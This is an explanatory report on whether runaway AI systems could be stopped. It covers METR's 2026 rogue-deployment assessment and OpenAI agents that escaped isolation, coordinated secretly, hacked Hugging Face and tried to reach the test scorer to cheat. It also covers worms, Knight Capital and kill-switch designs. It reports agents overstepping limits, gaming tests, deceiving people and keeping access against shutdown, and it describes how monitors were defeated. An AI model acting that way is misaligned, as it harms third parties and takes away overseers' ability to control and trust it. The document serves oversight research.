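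They also suggest giving robots no more computing power than they need. Cutting a robot's connection makes it far less useful to an AI if it receives its instructions from a data centre, but not if it can run a large model on board. Batteries also limit how long robots can operate. According to Rivière and Denain, the best four-legged robots last about two hours and wheeled ones 10 to 20. Some robots can return to their own chargers, as the one in Butter-Bench did, so people would have to cut power to the chargers as well.

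### Laboratories

Automated laboratories suit AI because their machines already take instructions from software. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had planned experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, studied the results and planned the next round. Six rounds, with more than 36,000 reactions in total, cut the cost of producing a protein to 40% below the previous best. People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures.

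Two companies set up a laboratory for GPT-5, paid for the materials and chose the goal, so the model did not have to persuade anyone to give it access. To find out how much of the improvement came from the model's capability, researchers would have to give a weaker model the same machines and the same number of experiments, since 36,000 attempts would help almost any method.

Models can also affect laboratories by advising the people who work in them. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. But the person at the bench still decides whether to follow the advice, and needs the materials and skill to do so.

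### Shops, errands and persuasion

People also did the physical work in Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the model could look for suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock. But it failed to make a profit in the first phase, because its mistakes added up and customers took advantage of its discounts.

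A model that can talk to people can influence them, but as those discounts show, they can also persuade it to give up money. An AI that relied on a bank account to hire workers would have to protect the account from its own customers and contractors.

The shop did better in the second phase, but by then Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles, all at about the same time. IntuitionLabs notes that nobody can say which change made the difference. Running the old model with the new tools would have been a simple way to find out.

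Office workers who know they are part of an experiment are also unusually friendly customers and helpers. Elsewhere, an AI agent can hire strangers through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 and lets agents offer people money for physical errands. The agent no longer has to find a willing person by itself. The site's existence doesn't show how many errands people complete as asked, or how often they refuse errands that look suspicious. The website and the payment company can also close an agent's account, however well the agent writes its job offers.

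The best evidence on persuasion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. It measured how much conversations with 19 language models about 707 political issues changed the opinions of nearly 77,000 people.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training and instructions mattered more. Additional training aimed at persuasion increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by as much as 27%. The researchers traced both gains to the models' use of more information in their arguments. The same methods also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

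So a more capable system will not necessarily find more weaknesses in its human guards. A developer could train a modest model to be considerably more persuasive and leave a more capable one without that training. But changing somebody's opinion of a tax is easier than getting a technician to unlock a cabinet, because the technician could lose their job. The study doesn't show whether size or training would matter more for requests of that kind.

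### Help from the experimenters

The interfaces differ in how much greater capability has achieved and in what somebody else had to provide:

| Interface | Where newer models did better | What other people provided | What still limited the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Completing whole simulated networks | A simulated plant | Failure in most attempts |
| Robots | Connecting, navigating and simple handling | Robots, power, cables and often ready-made movement skills | Delicate contact, speed and unfamiliar places |
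| Laboratories | Advice and planning of experiments | Machines, materials and staff | Handling of materials |
| Shops | Unclear, because the tools and roles changed too | Premises and physical labor | Mistakes and customers' bargaining |
| Persuasion | Changing opinions, though special training added more | Volunteers willing to talk | Unknown for costly or risky requests |

Some of the help the models got in these tests raised their scores a great deal. Berman and colleagues paused their simulator whenever a model was working out its next move. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright, but the models could produce only one every few seconds, so a real robot would have fallen over long before the next command arrived. Huxiu mentions a later attempt to have GPT-6 Astra control a four-legged robot's movements directly, which lasted five seconds for the same reason.

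Small pieces of information can matter as much as a new generation of models. On ten tasks with a robot arm, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when Berman and colleagues gave it a cursor that reported which object it was pointing at and how far away that object was. In the October contest, models that recognized a pot still held it awkwardly until they got a hint to take it by the handles. Andon Labs first planned Butter-Bench as one long delivery in which the robot could drive at most four metres at a time. The models failed so regularly that it split the delivery into parts and lifted the limit for most of the parts.

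Other choices in test design made the models look less capable than they might be in practice. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model on its own understates what it could do with a competent controller, as a company would normally use it. The hint given to the team without Claude in 2025 also reduced the measured advantage of having Claude.

More capable models can increasingly provide the software part of this help themselves. Berman and colleagues found that, on a good run, a general model could write and download the tools it needed to walk a robot slowly through a maze. The models in the humanoid test wrote their own notes and code during practice. But a model still needs a person, or another machine that somebody has already connected, to provide cables, charged batteries and deliveries of stock.

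## How runaway AI agents were found and stopped in 2026

In nearly all the tests of robots and laboratories, researchers decided what the AI would be connected to. AI companies have already made many such decisions about their own agents, which write code and run experiments on internal computers. In 2026, outside evaluators assessed whether such agents could escape human control. A few months later, OpenAI had to stop a large group of agents that had gone far beyond their task.

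### METR's assessment of four companies

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started one between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

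METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains what "robust" means here. The agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. So in early 2026, a company that knew about a rogue deployment and tried hard to stop it would probably have succeeded, but the finding is less reassuring about a company that hadn't noticed one.

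The agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. A hidden deployment would depend heavily on those weaker skills. When given hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

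In one exercise, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. A model's written reasoning is the equivalent of those notes, so this protection depends on the company monitoring that reasoning.

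METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Newer models have also generally done better than older ones on tests of the skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Its conclusion about shutdown is a judgment based on the agents' abilities, which is weaker evidence than a drill in which a company tracked down a real rogue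 deployment.

### Forty days of warning signs

The closest thing to such a drill happened by accident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

These agents don't quite fit the definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched them and knew they were running, although it didn't know what they were doing. The incident is an easier case for a kill switch than a true rogue deployment would be, because OpenAI controlled the computers, had a list of its test runs and could end them.

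The first signs appeared about two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new research models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet from places where they should have had no access. An internal team noticed both behaviors around that time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people who led the response in early July did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant.

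A second chance to stop the agents came on 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and recognized that agents were exchanging messages through a shared internal service, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before.

The setting may help explain that advice. OpenAI runs these tests to measure how well its models can attack software, and it had deliberately turned off some of their safeguards, so activity that would look alarming on an ordinary office network can look like part of the test.

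### The first intervention

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the shared service, which forced OpenAI to act. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken administrator control, and later that day they took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after OpenAI opened a security incident.

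The intervention blocked the route the agents had used, as its designers intended, and the rebuild also erased the agents' message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The earliest runs that outside investigators later examined began at about 21:00 UTC that day, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route.

OpenAI itself had started the new runs of 8 July, so those agents had not survived a shutdown. Staff had repaired one weakness and then restarted the same kind of agent on the same kind of task. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that rarely gives up on an impossible task has a strong reason to look for a way around it.

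Erasing the message board removed the agents' notes, but the main model may have retained behavior it learned in training. That training had included the weeks when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model.

### The victim finds the attack first

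The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) counts 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight AI model (one that anyone can download and run).

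By then, many of the agents had already stopped. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The eleven agents it ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that day. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which.

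This unexplained partial shutdown sharply reduced activity on the message board but did not end the attack. According to OpenAI's log, the remaining agents gained further access to Hugging Face's internal network that evening and were copying its source code shortly after midnight. Hugging Face did not lock them out until 13 July.

Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had told law enforcement, The Record reported. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

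For about a week, Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not switch off the agents. OpenAI could have switched them off, but it did not know they were responsible. Hugging Face could still protect its own systems by shutting the agents out. A victim with weaker monitoring might have noticed nothing until OpenAI told it, and a kill switch at OpenAI would not have shortened that wait. The agents kept running at OpenAI and turned to its internal network.

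### Detection and shutdown at OpenAI

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could take about 900 actions in that time.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, the last at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The timing may have slowed the response, but agents work the same hours every day.

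On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared the stolen credentials each had found and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created, blocked the test from running anywhere in the company, and cut back its research systems' external connections. It announced its role on 21 July.

Stopping the model everywhere took longer, even though a single company, OpenAI, owned the computers and wanted to find every copy. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked away the files needed to run it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. Staff later found one more saved version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

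The delays below come from OpenAI's technical report, except that Wijk and colleagues supply the date of Hugging Face's lockout. Times are in UTC.

| From | To | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: an internal team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access | 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | About 40 days |
| 27 June: a security alert leads staff to the test, which they leave running | 5 July: OpenAI takes the shared service offline | 8 days |
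| 6 July, 01:16: the rebuilt service starts | 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet again | 47 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38: agents first extract data from Hugging Face | 13 July: Hugging Face locks them out | About 2 days |
| 11 July: agents break into Hugging Face | 20 July: OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents | 9 days |
| 19 July, 12:03: a new security alert | 19 July, 17:37: OpenAI begins to stop the test runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
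| 19 July: OpenAI begins to stop the test runs | 29 July: it shuts down the last version it had missed | 10 days |

### What failed

The longest delays came before anyone tried to stop the agents. Once OpenAI decided to end the test runs, the agents could not prevent it, which counts against the strongest form of the disconnection claim, at least for agents in this position. The delays count against the kill-switch assumption, because a working switch was of little use during the 40 days when nobody decided to press it.

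One team had seen the agents' messages in late May, and responders saw them again on 27 June. The people in charge in early July did not know about these sightings. They treated the problem as a damaged service rather than a large group of cooperating agents, a mistake that a better kill switch would not have corrected.

OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models and could have warned it, but it did not use that software in these tests. METR's reassuring finding about monitors in the spring had depended on the monitors reading such reasoning. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

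Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the incident, staff would also need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. But the rule covers the most severe alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning, and the alert of 27 June came from an ordinary security tool, so the rule would have helped only if one of those monitors had raised the alarm too. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff it alerts don't respond.

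The methods for stopping the agents also had weaknesses. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which suggests that responders in July had no quick way to do so. Ending a run also did not remove what its agents had obtained. On 19 July, agents from a different model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Anyone who stops a group of agents therefore also has to cancel their accounts and keys, or later agents may use them.

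### How much capability mattered

Breaking into Hugging Face took considerable skill, including finding previously unknown weaknesses in software. A much weaker model would probably have remained stuck in its test environment. In that sense, the incident supports the claim that greater capability gives an AI more reliable access. OpenAI's agents obtained interfaces that nobody had given them, and they did so against a real, well-defended company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

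But other differences mattered too. The research model that drove the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, though that share also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI had launched.

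OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. Only a small share found the message board, but those that did could divide up the work and pass on discoveries. The investigators believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 from its level in the simpler research set-up. This is close to the comparison needed to answer the question, because the conditions changed while the models' underlying capability stayed the same. The experiment is preliminary and OpenAI's own, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss. It measures what the models tend to do rather than whether anyone could stop them.

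### What the agents were trying to do

The Hugging Face incident is a limited test of whether an AI could avoid being stopped, because the models ran on OpenAI's own computers. They also ran programs on Hugging Face's servers and on a rented computer belonging to another company's customer, but once OpenAI stopped the models, nothing was left to direct those programs. If the agents had been running copies of the model elsewhere, OpenAI's switch would not have stopped those copies.

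Most of the agents were trying to get a better test score. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the software that scored the test, and roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many already had the correct answers but believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved those agents' scores.

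Neither investigation found agents that tried to keep running when staff wanted to stop them. Some agents risked ending their own runs to gather information for the others. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". As LeCun would predict, the agents didn't seem to have a general instinct for self-preservation.

However, Russell's argument fits the details rather well. Agents that hesitated to end their runs mostly worried about losing the chance to complete their task, and some became willing once they believed they had already lost it. They seem to have valued continuing only as a means of passing the test, so an agent that still expected to pass would have had more reason to object.

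Agents backed up their notes in case their computers restarted, handed unfinished work to successors and created accounts that could outlast a single run. These steps preserved the group's work and access, and could have made the group harder to stop, even if no agent intended that. When Hugging Face cancelled the agents' credentials on 13 July, one agent considered creating a new one, found that it lacked the access to do so and decided to wait. Another told the group that this route was no longer available.

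The evidence about motives is also incomplete. The independent investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it did not examine the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. They found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

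Few of the agents had a chance to resist a shutdown. Those that stopped together on 12 July apparently had no warning, so the fact that they stopped doesn't show whether they would have tried to prevent it.

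## Simple programs that were hard to stop, and some that were not

OpenAI's agents were highly capable, but they ran on one company's computers and stopped when staff ended their runs. Much simpler programs have survived years of attempts to remove them. None of the programs described below could plan, learn or hold a conversation, so something other than intelligence made them hard to stop.

### The Morris worm

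A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one onto the internet. The internet at the time linked about 60,000 computers, mainly for researchers, and by early the next morning the worm was running on thousands of them.

Nobody knows exactly how many machines the worm infected. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which estimated that a tenth of its machines had been infected. Someone then applied that proportion to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users about their machines thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

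Most sites got rid of the worm within two days, thanks largely to university experts. But nobody was in charge of the internet as a whole, and people who found the worm didn't know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected themselves. GAO found that this worked in the short run but delayed news of the repairs.

In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist who helped fight the worm at Purdue University, gives an hour-by-hour account of the delays. Morris phoned a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with advice on stopping the worm, but overloaded machines and networks delayed the message for more than 24 hours. Spafford's own warning, sent at 8:18 a.m., reached the University of Maryland at nine that evening. In the afternoon, Purdue's staff discovered that the worm was returning to machines they had already repaired, because the first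 repair was incomplete. People at Berkeley and MIT had known this for over 12 hours but had not told everyone else.

The worm kept spreading after its author passed on a warning. Monitors recorded the last infection attempts in early December, a month after the release.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it exploited. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. At one research institute, infection attempts rose overnight from about 3,000 to 115,000 an hour.

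Computers infected with the Conficker worm looked for new instructions each day at 250 internet addresses. The worm's author needed to register only one of them, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, security researchers and the companies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. Four days after they announced the group in February 2009, researchers identified a version of the worm that could receive updates in another way. The next version chose from 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to get more than 100 countries to cooperate.

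The working group made two mistakes in March that let the worm's author update more machines, but it blocked most of the addresses. ICANN (2010), the organization that coordinates internet addresses, describes a containment effort of nearly a year. The Rendon Group based its favorable assessment on interviews with 15 members of the working group, who were partly judging their own work. The members said their biggest failure was not removing the worm from people's computers. A year after its release, the early versions were still on between 5 and 13 million machines.

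Nearly a million infected machines were left after six years, although the worm's operators had long since abandoned it, as Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, found. They fitted a curve to the number of infections in each of 62 countries. After the peak, the number in the median country fell as

N(*t*) = N₀ × e^(−0.009*t*),

where N₀ is the number at the peak and *t* is the time in weeks. This is a decline of 37% a year. At that rate, the number of infections halves every 77 weeks and takes almost five years to fall by 90%.

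Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how quickly Conficker infections declined. Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did warn their customers reported that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on.

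The defenders had therefore largely separated Conficker from its author within months, but they could not get rid of the copies.

### Emotet and Mozi

Police had more control over Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers that its operators used to spread other harmful software. US authorities counted more than 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021. That January, police from eight countries took over the servers that controlled the network and began using them to send infected machines a timed update, which removed Emotet on 25 April. The update worked as a kill switch for the existing copies, but it did not stop the operators from making new ones. By November 2021 they had rebuilt Emotet with the help of another criminal network, whose infected computers distributed the new version.

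Mozi, a worm that infects devices such as home routers and video recorders, has lasted without any such help. In late 2023 somebody, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent infected devices a program that replaced Mozi and shut it down. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen still found an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025, despite earlier reports of a complete takedown. They saw no new versions of the worm and no new instructions from its operators.

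Half of the individual infections ended within about ten hours. But Mozi survived because every infected device spreads its own copy of the worm, and because people keep using devices with old, unrepaired flaws. The researchers suspect that a rise in infections in Pakistan in September 2025 came from old devices that people had newly connected.

A few devices also connect much of the network. Mohammed and colleagues mapped Mozi's connections for roughly four months and identified 83 devices that stayed active throughout. Of all infected devices, 71% had listed at least one of those 83 as a contact. Removing them might do more damage to Mozi than removing thousands of others, but somebody would first have to find their owners.

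### WannaCry

Registering an internet address for about $10 stopped most of WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. The worm began spreading around the world on 12 May 2017 and eventually infected more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. On the first afternoon, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an address that nobody owned. He registered it, hoping to track the infections.

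Each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact this address before doing anything else, and shut itself down if it got an answer. Once Hutchins owned the address, every new copy that could reach it shut down, so he didn't need to find the infected computers or persuade their owners to act.

Stopping WannaCry this way took luck. The people who wrote WannaCry probably included the check to make the program harder to study, and they had left the address unregistered, so anyone could buy it. Hutchins registered it without knowing what that would do.

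The registration also did not unlock any files or protect computers that could not reach the address. Altered versions appeared within days. Some checked other addresses, which researchers also registered, and at least one had no check, although a fault prevented it from locking files. A competent opponent could have released a working version without the check that same weekend. More than a year later, a WannaCry variant interrupted production at the chipmaker TSMC, so unpatched machines were still at risk despite the successful stop.

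### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, owned the computers that ran its trading program and could have disconnected them at any time. It still lost more than $460 million in the 45 minutes before it stopped the program on 1 August 2012, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

A technician had failed to install new software on one of Knight's eight order-routing servers. When the market opened, customers' orders sent to that server activated old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had stopped the old code from detecting when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each minute it took to stop the trading.

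Knight's staff had no procedure for halting the program, and they looked for the fault while it was still trading. To try to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers working properly, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Staff also saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the program that sent the orders. At the average pace that morning, the unwanted positions would have exceeded $2 million in about a second.

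Wiener described this danger of a machine acting faster than people can correct it, although Knight's program had not learned anything. The SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had also received a warning ten months earlier, when one of its systems traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that fault without reviewing its other controls, much as OpenAI repaired one weakness in July 2026 and restarted its tests.

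### Stop controls in trading rules

US rules already required better controls than Knight had. A rule the SEC adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

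European rules also require a kill switch. The British version, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. The European Union's markets regulator regards the ability to cancel orders as essential to managing risk and keeping markets orderly (ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017)).

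A power to cancel unexecuted orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. An automatic limit would have helped more, because it would have worked without anyone noticing the problem or deciding to act. The requirement to trace each order would also have helped, since Knight's staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted positions were coming from.

### What made the difference

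The six programs differed widely in speed, but the fastest one was not the hardest to stop:

| Program | Speed | Copies | Who controlled the machines | Did a human opponent adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Thousands of computers overnight | About 1,000 to 6,000 | Many universities and laboratories | No | Most sites clear in two days |
| Conficker | 115,000 infection attempts an hour at one monitoring site | Millions | Millions of separate owners | Yes, with five versions in under five months | Nearly a million infections after six years |
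| Emotet | Built up over months | Over 1.6 million in under ten months | Separate owners, though police seized the control servers | Yes, by rebuilding it | Back ten months after the takedown |
| Mozi | Half of infections over within ten hours, but constantly replaced | About 12,500 seen each day in 2025 | Owners of neglected devices | No sign of it | Active two years after a kill switch |
| WannaCry | Worldwide within hours | Over 200,000 | Separate owners | Barely | Mostly stopped the same day, with later outbreaks |
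| Knight Capital's program | About 1,500 trades a second | One faulty server, then eight | Knight alone | No | Stopped after 45 minutes and a loss of over $460 million |

Simple systems can therefore be hard to stop. Conficker and Mozi lasted because they copied themselves onto machines whose owners did not maintain them, and because nobody could make all those owners act. Knight's program had neither advantage and did its damage only because the company was slow to disconnect it.

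How noticeable a program was also affected how hard it was to stop. The Morris worm copied itself onto the same machines so many times that some crashed, which made it hard to miss. Conficker used little of a computer's capacity, so owners had less reason to look for it.

These cases are famous, and people remember Conficker partly because it was so persistent, so we can't use them to estimate how often simple programs survive removal attempts. But they show that a program can be very hard to remove without being intelligent, so an AI system that was equally hard to remove would not by itself be evidence for the disconnection claim.

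### What intelligence could add

The Conficker worm depended on its author to respond to defenders. The author followed security research closely, and one version of the worm used an encryption method that researchers had published barely two months earlier. When defenders blocked one way of sending instructions to the worm, the author added others.

This adaptation helped the author keep control of the worm more than it helped the worm survive. The version with 50,000 addresses mainly reached computers that earlier versions had already infected. According to the Rendon Group, the number of internet addresses where that version was detected fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. The older, simpler versions levelled off at about six million.

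A capable AI could adapt without a human updating it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet about three hours after the company restarted its tests. Such an AI could also exploit new weaknesses as people fixed the old ones. Mozi cannot do this, and Conficker seems to have stopped growing when it ran out of vulnerable machines. But a large AI model could not run on a home router, so it could not use many of the machines that kept Mozi running.

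Defenders would benefit from AI too. The Conficker Working Group depended on researchers who worked out within weeks how each new version chose its addresses, and several members thought six months would have been far too late. AI could shorten that analysis to hours. It would help less with getting address registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate, or with persuading a million people to repair computers that seem to work.

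## Where an AI system can be switched off and what each switch needs

The people fighting the Conficker worm could not switch off the infected computers because those computers belonged to millions of strangers. Large AI models mostly run in data centres owned by far fewer companies, so their switches are easier to list. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts these switches into levels, ranging from chips and buildings to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical control to carry out a shutdown, which may not be the company that made the model.

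Most levels have both narrow and broad switches. On a network, staff can block one address or thousands, and in a data centre they can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Narrow switches do less damage, so staff can justify using them sooner. If stopping a system costs *C* and leaving a dangerous one running would cost *H*, stopping it makes sense once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds *C*/*H*. If *H* is $50 million and pausing one agent costs $100, staff should pause it when the chance is above one in 500,000. If their only switch cuts off the whole building at a cost of $10 million, they should wait until the chance exceeds 20%, which may take hours of investigation to establish.

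### From the account to the power grid

The most precise switches are in software. A developer or cloud provider can cancel one agent's credentials, close one customer's account or block a harness, the software that gives a model its tools. If staff pick the right target, only that customer's work stops. A developer can also shut down a model, which stops the work of everyone who uses it.

A network switch cuts a system off from the outside world but leaves it running. Blocking a single address may affect one machine, while disconnecting a building takes every customer inside offline. Cutting the connection is easy if the company that runs the servers cooperates. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote RAND's study of hijacked robots, as saying that a local switch is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." If the company refuses, the switches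 belong to the carriers that move internet traffic, the exchanges where networks meet, and colocation companies, which rent out space in data centres. Once cut off, the system can still operate any machine connected to it inside the building, and it regains outside access as soon as somebody restores the link.

Disconnecting a chip stops the computation itself. The server operator can do this without affecting customers using other chips. Since the strongest systems run across many computers, staff also need a record of which chips are running each copy.

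The operator of a data centre can shut down the whole building, which stops every program in it, including those of tenants unconnected to the problem. A utility or grid operator can cut the building's electricity from outside without anyone's help. This is the least selective switch because it can disrupt other customers' supply, and it doesn't shut off the building's own batteries and generators.

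The right switch depends on the incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the person's address or access. Stopping an agent that has left its test environment without the company's knowledge may require several broad switches at once, so several owners would have to cooperate.

### A signal that keeps chips running

To use any of these switches, somebody has to send a command or disconnect something. Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, instead proposes that every data-centre chip should stop working unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute.

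The chip would have to check that each message was genuine, for example by its digital signature, and measure the time since the last one. The check would have to be in hardware that no program on the chip could alter.

Such a keep-alive signal would remove much of the need to search for copies. If the authorities stopped sending it, every chip that needed it would stop within about a minute, even one running a copy that nobody knew about. A system that cut its own communications to avoid a shutdown order would also lose the signal and stop. Greater intelligence would not help a program get around a sound hardware check, but the program could still try to persuade the people who send the signal to keep sending it.

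The main drawback is that an accidental interruption would also stop the chips. Suppose each message has a one-in-a-million chance of going missing. A chip that needs one message a minute needs 525,600 a year, so if it stopped at the first missing message, it would have a 41% chance of at least one needless stop a year. Designers could let the chip miss a few messages first, but that would make the switch slower, and it wouldn't help if the sender broke down for an hour. An attacker who blocked the signal could also stop every hospital and bank that relied on these chips.

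Sending a separate signal to each site would limit the damage, but the authorities would again have to know which site to cut off. Chips without the feature would keep working, so the switch wouldn't cover most computers until owners replaced their old hardware. Nitzberg himself calls the AI kill switch "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

### The Brown University ladder

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, examine whether US authorities could stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. Their white paper, from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out six steps of escalation and a reason why each may fail:

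1. The developer, or the company using the model, detects the problem. This fails if the system conceals its activity or nobody is watching carefully enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network and cancels its credentials. The agent may have accounts that no human knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. Copies may already be running on infrastructure that the developer doesn't control.
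4. The operator shuts down the data centre. The operator may be unwilling or unreachable, or the system may have compromised it, and getting a court order takes time.
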